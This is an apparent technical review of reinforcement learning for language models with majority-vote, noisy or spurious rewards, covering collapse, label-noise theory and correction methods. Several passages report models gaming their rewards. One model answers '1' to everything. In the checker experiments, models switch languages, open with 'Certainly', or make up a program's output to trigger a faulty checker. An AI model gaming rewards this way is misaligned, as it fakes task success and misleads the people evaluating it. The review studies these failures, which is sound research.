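To see how far voting scales, He et al. trained the same model on about 17,000 problems. At first it kept pace with a model trained on true labels, but then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of attempts. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

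In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight attempts per problem, and the model collapsed into answering "1" to everything. Its average reward, which included a point for correct formatting, rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The remaining correct answers were coincidental, since about 2.4% of the problems have the answer 1. In one printed solution, the model correctly works out that a sum is −5/3 and then gives 1 as its final answer.

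Ye and colleagues start their explanation with the parameters that all problems share. Making "1" more likely on one problem makes it slightly more likely on the others, where it then wins more votes. Changing the few answer tokens also incurs a smaller penalty than changing a long rationale. In their measurements, predictions for answer tokens diverged from the original model's much faster than those for reasoning tokens. Once all eight attempts agree, the reward no longer changes the model.

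A better starting model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was trained on majority votes, its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1% over ten passes through the data.

He and colleagues conclude that training on small sets of questions is safe because it changes the model only locally. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that safety also depends on the model's ability. They tested five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions, and reported results from the final checkpoint instead of the best one. TTRL collapsed in three of the 30 cases. Two of the collapses were on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, and involved models that started below 1% accuracy. In one collapse on that test, agreement approached 100% while almost none of the vote labels were correct.

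### Abstaining when agreement is weak

Since narrow wins are unreliable, training can ignore them. SCRL, a method from Yan and colleagues, rewards the winning answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the restaurant example, 96 has exactly 37.5% but leads 108 by only 6.25 points, so no answer counts as correct.

SCRL can still learn from such a group by penalizing unlikely answers. It treats an answer as wrong if the answer has less than 12.5% of the votes and the model was at least as uncertain as average when writing the attempts that led to it. The answer 106, which only one attempt reached, could meet both conditions. The uncertainty condition is meant to avoid penalizing correct answers that the model rarely finds.

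The table compares SCRL with TTRL, using 32 attempts per vote. Minerva is a set of mathematical problems from physics.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B, before | TTRL | SCRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | TTRL | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 16.8 | 26.9 |
| AMC | 23.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 34.0 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| MATH-500 | 50.0 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 46.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| Minerva | 21.4 | 31.6 | 29.5 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 41.6 |
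| GPQA | 21.6 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 25.4 |

SCRL improved on TTRL most on AIME 2025, where votes are most scattered, and on Minerva with the larger model. TTRL became unstable in that Minerva run, and its best score before it deteriorated was 14.5%. The two methods had similar scores elsewhere.

Penalizing unlikely answers seems to matter at least as much as abstaining. For the 3-billion-parameter model, SCRL's AIME 2025 accuracy fell from 8.4% to 3.9% without the conditions for a winning answer, and to 1.2% without the penalties. On AMC, removing the conditions made almost no difference (41.8% against 41.5%), while removing the penalties lowered accuracy to 37.7%. The AIME differences are only one or two problems, so the AMC result deserves some weight.

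If a method abstains too often, the model has little to learn from. With the smaller model, SCRL did worse than plain voting on Minerva. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of physics and to correct answers splitting the vote because they differ in rounding or form. SCRL then withholds the reward even when most attempts are essentially right.

Wang and colleagues' method trains on pairs of attempts, one with the chosen answer and one without, and makes more cautious updates when agreement is weak. It matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 cases, though that count includes four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed.

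### Masking the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues prevent collapse with OM-GRPO, which still uses the votes to score each attempt but skips the tokens of the final answer in the update. The model can then raise its reward only by changing the reasoning that comes before the answer.

OM-GRPO also uses a finer reward and additional votes. The table shows average accuracy over nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. For majority voting, the accuracy is from the best checkpoint before any collapse.

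| Model | Before | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

OM-GRPO's average gain over voting is modest, but its training stayed stable for ten passes through the data without anyone having to choose when to stop. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at 80.3%, close to its peak of 80.6%. Removing only the mask brought back the collapse.

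The mask doesn't have to be complete. Training remained stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the normal update, declined gradually at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. This supports the view that the answer tokens drive the collapse. But masking can't correct a wrong vote, so in the restaurant example, training would still strengthen the reasoning that leaves out the appetizer.

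### Finer rewards and extra votes

A majority-vote label treats the second most common answer like any other losing answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this discards useful information, since the correct answer is sometimes among the less common ones. OM-GRPO keeps some of that information by setting each answer's reward equal to its share of the votes.

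In the restaurant example, the vote-share rewards would be 0.375 for 96, 0.3125 for 108, 0.25 for 90 and 0.0625 for 106. After GRPO's usual scaling, the advantages are +0.89, +0.10, −0.69 and −3.05, respectively. Training still encourages the wrong answer, 96, the most, but it no longer discourages the correct answer, 108. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, replacing vote-share rewards with an all-or-nothing reward lowered the average score by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

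OM-GRPO obtains more votes by having the model compare its own solutions. The model reads two of its attempts at a problem and gives a final answer without writing a new rationale. Eight attempts form 56 ordered pairs, so with the eight original answers, the model has 64 votes. When exactly one of the two solutions was right, the model eventually chose the correct answer about 90% of the time.

These extra votes raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average from 34.4% to 35.2%. Making 64 full attempts instead left the average at 34.4% and took 22 hours 41 minutes, while the comparisons took 6 hours 14 minutes. This fits the analysis of Wang and colleagues, in which more attempts only make the vote converge on the answer the model is already most likely to give. Comparisons can change which answer wins if the model identifies a sound solution more reliably than it produces one.

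### Keeping old votes

Offline training avoids the feedback loop by fixing the labels in advance. Huang and colleagues collected all of PaLM's votes before fine-tuning, so mistakes the model learned during training couldn't affect the labels. But the labels also couldn't improve, which may be why PaLM's single attempts after fine-tuning were still slightly less accurate than its original majority vote.

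Wang and colleagues store a model's solutions to a problem the first time all its attempts agree. If a later vote on the same problem produces a different winner, the model trains on the stored solutions instead. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, this raised final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%. The method relies on the earlier answer being the better one, so it can also preserve a mistake.

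### When there is nothing to count

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare. Two correct proofs of the same theorem hardly ever use the same words, and a request for a story or advice has no single right response. EMPO, a method described by He and colleagues, groups responses by meaning and rewards each one according to the size of its group. This works for ordinary-language answers that say the same thing in different words. Proofs are harder to group, because two valid arguments may share little except their conclusion, which the problem already states.

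Another option is to reward the model's confidence, which requires no comparison between responses. The reward can be low entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on few candidates for each next token, or it can be the probability of the whole response. Both can fail in ways that voting does not. In experiments by He and colleagues, entropy rewards led to repetitive text because repeated words are easy to predict, and the probability reward led to very short responses because every extra token lowers the response's probability. RENT, an entropy method, collapsed in 11 of Wang and colleagues' 30 cases, compared with three for TTRL.

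Ye and colleagues tried an entropy reward on WritingBench, a collection of open-ended writing tasks. The model soon answered almost every request with three dots. When they masked the answer tokens, the scores fell at first, then recovered. A language model rated the final responses 4.04 on average, compared with 3.52 for responses from the last checkpoint before the unmasked run collapsed. The mask made training more stable, but this comparison doesn't show that training improved the model's writing.

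A reward model that scores reasoning steps could also replace the vote. Ye and colleagues tested three such models on mathematics problems without answer labels, and all three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 training steps. In one run, accuracy fell from about 53% to zero.

He et al. see more promise in checks that don't use the model to evaluate its own work. A program can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and this check remains reliable as the model improves. But it requires a formal version of the problem, which most written proofs lack. Ordinary text can also provide rewards. In a method called RLP, the model reasons before predicting the next token of an unlabelled text and earns a reward if the reasoning improves the prediction. This resembles the likelihood rewards for reference solutions, but any text can replace the solution.

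## How much harm do wrong labels do?

Answer keys contain mistakes, and the programs that check answers against them introduce others. These mistakes lead to wrong rewards, as do wrong majority votes. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In one experiment, a model learned almost as well when 40% of the questions had their rewards reversed. In another, training on wrong labels helped a model no more than rewarding it for putting its answer in a box.

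### How random errors shrink the signal

Let the false-positive rate ρ⁺ be the share of wrong attempts that get a reward (false acceptances), and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ the share of correct attempts that don't (false rejections). If *r* is the reward an attempt deserves (1 or 0) and the errors are random, the reward it receives, *r̃*, has the average

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r.$$

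For a wrong attempt this is ρ⁺, and for a correct one it is 1 − ρ⁻. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺. What remains is the true signal multiplied by

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, *J* is 0.7. Correct attempts receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.7 instead of 1.

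GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes random errors more harmful on hard problems. In a large group with the same error rates, if half the attempts are correct, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts shrinks from 2.00 to 1.41, or to about *J* times its original size. If only one attempt in a hundred is correct, the gap shrinks from 10.05 to 2.26, because there are about ten false positives for every real success.

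Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a whole training run. In their simplest case, the model's attempts at a problem are either good or bad, and the probability *p* of a bad one changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *J* can be negative, so its sign determines the direction:

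- If *J* is above zero, *p* falls towards 0. A smaller *J* makes learning slower but doesn't change where it ends.
- If *J* is zero, the rewards carry no information and accuracy only drifts.
- If *J* is below zero, *p* rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it could do.

This assumes that the model sometimes solves the problem and that training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, *p* settles at an intermediate value that depends on *J*, so random errors also lower the final accuracy.

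Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for two passes over about 10,000 problems, reversing the unit tests' verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
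| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The direction of learning changed at *J* = 0, as predicted. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment didn't establish that errors leave final accuracy unchanged.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same *J*. This may be because GRPO divides the signal by the standard deviation of the rewards. While most attempts are wrong, rewards vary more with false positives than with false negatives, so the signal shrinks more.

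### Why errors can cancel over a batch

A wrong majority vote rewards every attempt that shares the popular mistake, so majority voting doesn't produce random errors of this kind. Yet training on votes often works nearly as well as training on true labels, at least for a while. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at the whole update, which combines many problems.

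They split the update from vote labels into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp.$$

*G*_true is the update that true labels would have given for the same attempts, and *E*⊥ is perpendicular to it. Shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the true update that is lost. Misdirection, *R*, is the length of *E*⊥ divided by the length of *G*_true. If the true update would move the model 10 units north and the vote update would move it 9 north and 3 east, then β is 0.1, *R* is 0.3 and the vote update points about 18 degrees away from the true one. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes what the model learns.

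Random flips only shrink the average update. If each reward flips with probability ε, both error rates equal ε and *J* is 1 − 2ε. Flipping 20% of the rewards therefore shrinks the average update to 60% of its length without changing its direction, as long as training doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Individual updates still contain noise, but it has no consistent direction.

Wrong labels can also cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions on different problems. A sum of *B* equally long arrows grows in proportion to *B* if they all point the same way, but only to √*B* if their directions are unrelated. Let ε now be the share of problems with a wrong label, ρ_g the average cosine between the true gradients of two problems, and ρ_e the average cosine between two problems' errors. If errors and true gradients are equally long,

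$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

This example uses ε = 0.3 and ρ_g = 0.02, and that ρ_g is close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured in one model. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), *R* is 0.48 for a batch of 16 problems, 0.22 for 256 and 0.12 for 1,024. If the errors are as well aligned with each other as the true gradients are (ρ_e = ρ_g), *R* never falls below 0.3, however large the batch.

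To find out which case applies, the researchers computed the gradient of every attempt by five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which let them compare different rewards on identical attempts. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the average cosine between true gradients was 0.022 for problems where the majority was correct and 0.007 where it was wrong. The average cosine between the errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. In all five models, the average vote update pointed in the same direction as the average true update, within the margin of error.

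A wrong label also has little effect on the model's output for its own problem. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own gradient. The first training batch of the 4-billion-parameter model had 76 problems with a wrong majority answer. The researchers estimated that the batch's combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

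### Random errors and shared errors

Wilson and colleagues then deliberately changed the rewards for attempts by the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. They flipped a share of the rewards at random in one version, and in another flipped the same share by length, taking rewards from the longest correct attempts and giving them to the shortest wrong ones. The last column of the table gives the estimated cosine between the average update and the one from true labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

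| Source of the rewards | Wrong rewards (%) | Agreement with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8 | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 30.8 | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 9.7 | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4 | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Length alone | – | −0.42 |

At an error rate of 20%, flipping labels at random left the direction intact, but flipping them according to the attempt's length ruined it. The length rule favours short attempts on every problem, so its errors add up over the batch.

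A shared preference isn't always this harmful. The reward model also favours certain kinds of response on every problem, but its update was only slightly misdirected. The harm a preference does depends on whether it conflicts with correctness, as the length rule does by design.

### Similar updates, different results

Training on votes still didn't work as well as training on true labels. Wilson and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model once with each, on the same 256 problems per step. At step 20, the vote update delivered 98% of the true update and pointed 14 degrees away from it. By then, true labels had raised maj@64 on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while votes had raised it only to 77.2%.

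The difference was much smaller for single attempts, where accuracy rose by 26.2 points with true labels and 23.7 with votes. Training on votes mostly made the model give its preferred answer more consistently, but it also corrected some of those answers. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After training, the majority was correct on 13 of these, though none of them had contributed to the vote rewards. Of the 68 problems the original majority got right, only 3 had a wrong majority after training.

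Larger batches don't seem to close the gap, since doubling the batch to 512 problems made no clear difference. The errors may build up across steps. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the true gradients. This small similarity is enough to make the errors accumulate slightly faster than unrelated ones would. Longer runs have more steps over which errors can accumulate, and when self-voting collapses into the same answer for every problem, all problems share the same error.

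Label accuracy was again a poor predictor of how much of the true update the labels delivered. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the model's attempts with the original model's majority answers. These were correct on 33% of the problems, almost as often as the current model's votes (35%), but they delivered only 63% of the true update. The original model's votes can prevent a feedback loop, but they also seem to teach the model less.

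The gradient measurements cover two model families, but the training runs used a single Qwen model and lasted at most 26 steps.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model's behaviour can also change how often the checker is wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of decimal numbers, for which they had a perfect checker. They added faults to the checker one at a time and trained two models, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B.

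Random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark for formulas also mostly delayed learning, because the models stopped using the mark. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when the checker rejected correct answers in English, the model switched to Chinese.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One faulty checker accepted answers that were close to the correct number. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all attempts earned the same reward and learning stalled.

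Two other checkers gave full reward to any response that contained a certain word. With "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. The model opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. With "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model wrote a short program, made up its output and gave that as the answer instead of doing the arithmetic.

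This can't be predicted from an error rate measured before training. If the untrained model rarely writes "python", the checker makes few mistakes at first and *J* starts close to 1, then falls as training makes the word more common. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how common the trigger was at the start and how much advantage it brought. The models didn't exploit a word that earned the false reward only half the time.

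Using a perfect checker at every tenth step turned the plateaus into temporary delays. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### The dispute over robustness

The main evidence that training is robust to wrong labels comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They rewarded wrong attempts instead of correct ones on randomly chosen questions. Reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions still raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Savyasachi Gupta and Aniruddha Joshi.

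This is less surprising given that *J* is 0.2 here. Two thirds of the correctly rewarded questions offset the reversed ones, but the remaining third still push the model in the right direction. When half the questions had reversed rewards, *J* was zero and the model didn't learn.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the wider claim that RLVR tolerates bad data. They object that Lv and colleagues' random reversals don't resemble the errors of ordinary checking programs, which treat the same answer the same way every time. They also re-examined a dataset that other researchers had used to show that a model can learn from entirely wrong labels. Its labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a program had marked wrong.

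In a random sample of 20 of these labels, eight were correct. The program had missed some because the key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because it did not recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists, and used GPT-5 to catch equivalent forms that the comparison missed. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769. They found no correct labels in a final sample of 100 of those.

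Qwen2.5-Math-7B was less accurate when trained on the truly wrong labels than when trained on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC problems. Rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box worked about as well as training on the wrong labels, or better. The model trained on wrong labels still scored higher on single attempts than before training, perhaps because it had to box an answer to match even a wrong label. With several attempts per problem, it scored lower than before training.

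The wrong labels were mistakes the model already tended to make, so it matched them easily and training reinforced them. The average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct labels.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. In Text2SQL tasks, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query, and the reward depends on whether that query returns the same result as a reference query. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a popular collection, and corrected the 372 they found to be faulty. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is some of the strongest evidence that label quality matters in practice, because nobody introduced the errors on purpose and the models are much larger than those in most of these studies.

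### How both sides can be right

The results differ less when the shares of wrong labels are similar. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the MATH-500 score fell 3.8 points with 40% of questions reversed. When half the labels were wrong, the methods Zhu and Kang tested scored a little over 3 points below clean training on the same benchmark. Zhu and Kang's 9-point loss came from training on data with no correct labels. With 10% wrong labels, their average loss over five benchmarks was 1.5 points.

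The harm also depends on the kind of error, because a wrong label differs from a reversed reward. In the restaurant problem from the discussion of majority votes, five of 16 attempts gave the correct total of 108 dollars, and six left out the appetizer and got 96. The table shows how different errors would affect the five correct attempts.

| Reward rule | Attempts that earn the reward | Advantage of each correct attempt |
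|---|---|---|
| True label, 108 | The 5 correct ones | +1.48 |
| Reversed reward | The 11 wrong ones | −1.48 |
| Wrong label, 96 | The 6 that leave out the appetizer | −0.77 |
| Wrong label that no attempt reaches | None | 0 |

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. An inactive label wastes the problem but doesn't teach the model anything false. Zhu and Kang's labels were all active, since the model had written them itself.

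Even when a wrong label is active, as a wrong majority vote is, most wrong attempts don't match it and so correctly get no reward. At the start of one majority-vote run that *Checking the Checkers* cites, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The share of wrong labels can therefore be much larger than the share of wrong rewards.

Wrong labels can do harm even when the model's answers almost never match them. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Chance matches may be the cause, because a single rewarded attempt in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 for an answer that has nothing to do with the problem.

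Wrong labels also harm some models more than others. Lv and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although *J* was 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so a good result with Qwen is weak evidence that the labels were good enough.

Depending on the training setup, wrong labels can lower the final score rather than just slow learning. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random label flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed number of passes, penalized distance from the starting model and didn't clip the updates. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

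Wrong labels also did less harm when they affected whole groups in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, which the survey also covers. Reversing up to 15% of groups kept the best reward within 2 points of clean training, while flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This fits the way GRPO works. If all eight attempts at a problem fail and the whole group is reversed, they all earn 1, so every advantage is still zero. If each reward instead flips with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one failed attempt earns a reward, which adds noise to an update that should have been zero.

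### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, training can undo the shrinkage. Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two such corrections. The backward correction reverses the formula for the average reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

With error rates of 0.1 for wrong attempts and 0.2 for correct ones, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. Correct attempts then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and wrong ones average 0, which match the true rewards. The correction adds noise, which grows as *J* approaches zero. GRPO's scaling would cancel the correction, so the training code has to apply the correction after scaling.

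The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a small model can estimate this rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the answers that the program rejects. When the program rejected correct answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Neither correction identifies which problems have wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with the true error rates on data with 50% wrong labels and found no consistent gain. Four other variants of GRPO, with different clipping, sampling or scaling, did no better. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean labels. On the Text2SQL data, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected examples.

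A better checker helps when the labels are right but the checking program rejects equivalent answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the rejected answers, improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But a more accurate checker doesn't always lead to better training. Another model, xVerify, was far more accurate than a standard program but improved training by only 0.8 points.

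### Replacing suspect labels during training

Yang and colleagues try to correct the wrong labels. They observed that early in training, accuracy rises almost as fast on wrongly labelled problems as on the others, and only later falls behind. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that in a large batch, a problem's own label has little influence on how the model answers that problem. The model may therefore find the correct answer before the wrong label has had much effect.

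Online label refinement (OLR) uses the given labels for the first few passes through the data and records the majority answer to each problem. It then replaces a label with the current majority answer if the share of attempts that agree on the majority answer has been rising and the current majority answer was also the most common majority answer in earlier passes.

The researchers tested OLR on 800 problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. They made inactive labels from text the model was unlikely to write, and active labels from wrong answers it gave during training. The table shows the model's average after training.

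| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR helped at every error rate, but the gain varied irregularly. It was only 1.7 points with 30% active errors but 6.4 with 50%, so chance probably played a part. In the run with 50% active errors, over 90% of the majority answers on the problems OLR selected were correct. With 4,000 problems, OLR raised the average from 37.8% to 41.4% under active errors and from 40.5% to 46.1% under inactive ones.

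Majority voting without any labels reached 36.9% on the 800 problems, slightly better than plain GRPO with half the labels wrong. Having labels therefore didn't help when half were wrong, unless the method could identify which ones to trust.

Older techniques from image classification and similar tasks transferred poorly. A common one trains only on examples with a low loss, because models usually fit correct labels more easily. Under active errors, it reduced the average to 18.1%, well below the untrained model. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all attempts at a problem earned the same reward, so the technique selects problems the model can't learn from. Penalizing overconfident predictions did better, with a gain of 1.1 points.

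OLR shares the main weakness of majority voting. If the model becomes steadily more confident in the same wrong answer, both of OLR's conditions hold, and it can replace a correct label with that answer. Correcting labels by hand avoids this but takes expert time. For the Text2SQL data, one researcher proposed each correction and another checked it, and they repeated this until they agreed.

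## How much of a gain comes from the labels and how much from the model itself?

A model's score can rise during training even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under several rewards, one of which gave each attempt a 1 or a 0 at random. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training, and the table shows how many points it had gained after 300 steps.

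| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| True label | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Wrong label | A majority answer that a program marked wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Any attempt, with a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from the random, wrong-label and format rewards, and some got worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only with true labels.

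The 7.7-point difference between the gains of 29.1 and 21.4 points may not measure the labels' contribution, because true labels may produce some of the same improvement in a different way. The difference also depends on the test. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, true labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

It isn't obvious why random rewards help. Even if most of the attempts they reward are correct, so are most of the attempts they penalize, and GRPO's advantages average zero. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: a bias in GRPO's clipping, memorized test problems, and skills the model already had.

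### A bias from clipping

GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Clipping usually takes effect when this ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2. Between those limits, random rewards push a token up as often as down. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, and below 0.8 it does the opposite.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning or Memorization?* how this favours tokens that are already likely. A token with probability 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to leave the range at the top, which is impossible, so it can receive the extra upward push but never the downward one. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can receive both.

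When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although some runs improved by chance. They present the clipping bias as their explanation in the 2026 revision of the paper.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result with the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that it contributed at most about a seventeenth as much to the training objective as the unclipped part. In their runs, clipping made the model's output less varied but didn't reliably make it more accurate. Both groups saw large differences among their unclipped runs, so a few runs can't settle the question.

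Chen, Li and colleagues propose instead that random rewards harm stronger models less. Suppose that *n* of *G* attempts are correct. With true labels, the correct attempts together receive *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G* more reward than they would at the group's average. Random rewards remove this advantage on average. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if eight are correct but only 1.75 if 14 are. Results from an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fit this account. Random rewards without clipping raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. But the formula explains only why noise harms strong models less, not why they improve, because the loss equals the whole signal that true labels would have supplied.

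### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the model, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text word for word.

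They then built a benchmark that no model could have memorised. RandomCalculation consists of arithmetic expressions that a program generates from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Many answers have long decimals, so an exact check would hardly ever give a reward. The correct reward instead depends on how close the model's answer *a* is to the true value *b*:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,1) - 0.5\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\Big),$$

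where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100 when the true value is 100.5 earns about 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. The model improved steadily with correct rewards and passed the best score among 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and wrong labels gave at most small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, and these gains mostly disappeared on ten-step expressions. Reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's accuracy.

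This is good evidence that random rewards can't replace correct ones on a new task, but weaker evidence that memorisation explains the MATH-500 gains. The correct reward gave partial credit while the random one was all or nothing, and long arithmetic tests a narrower skill than competition mathematics.

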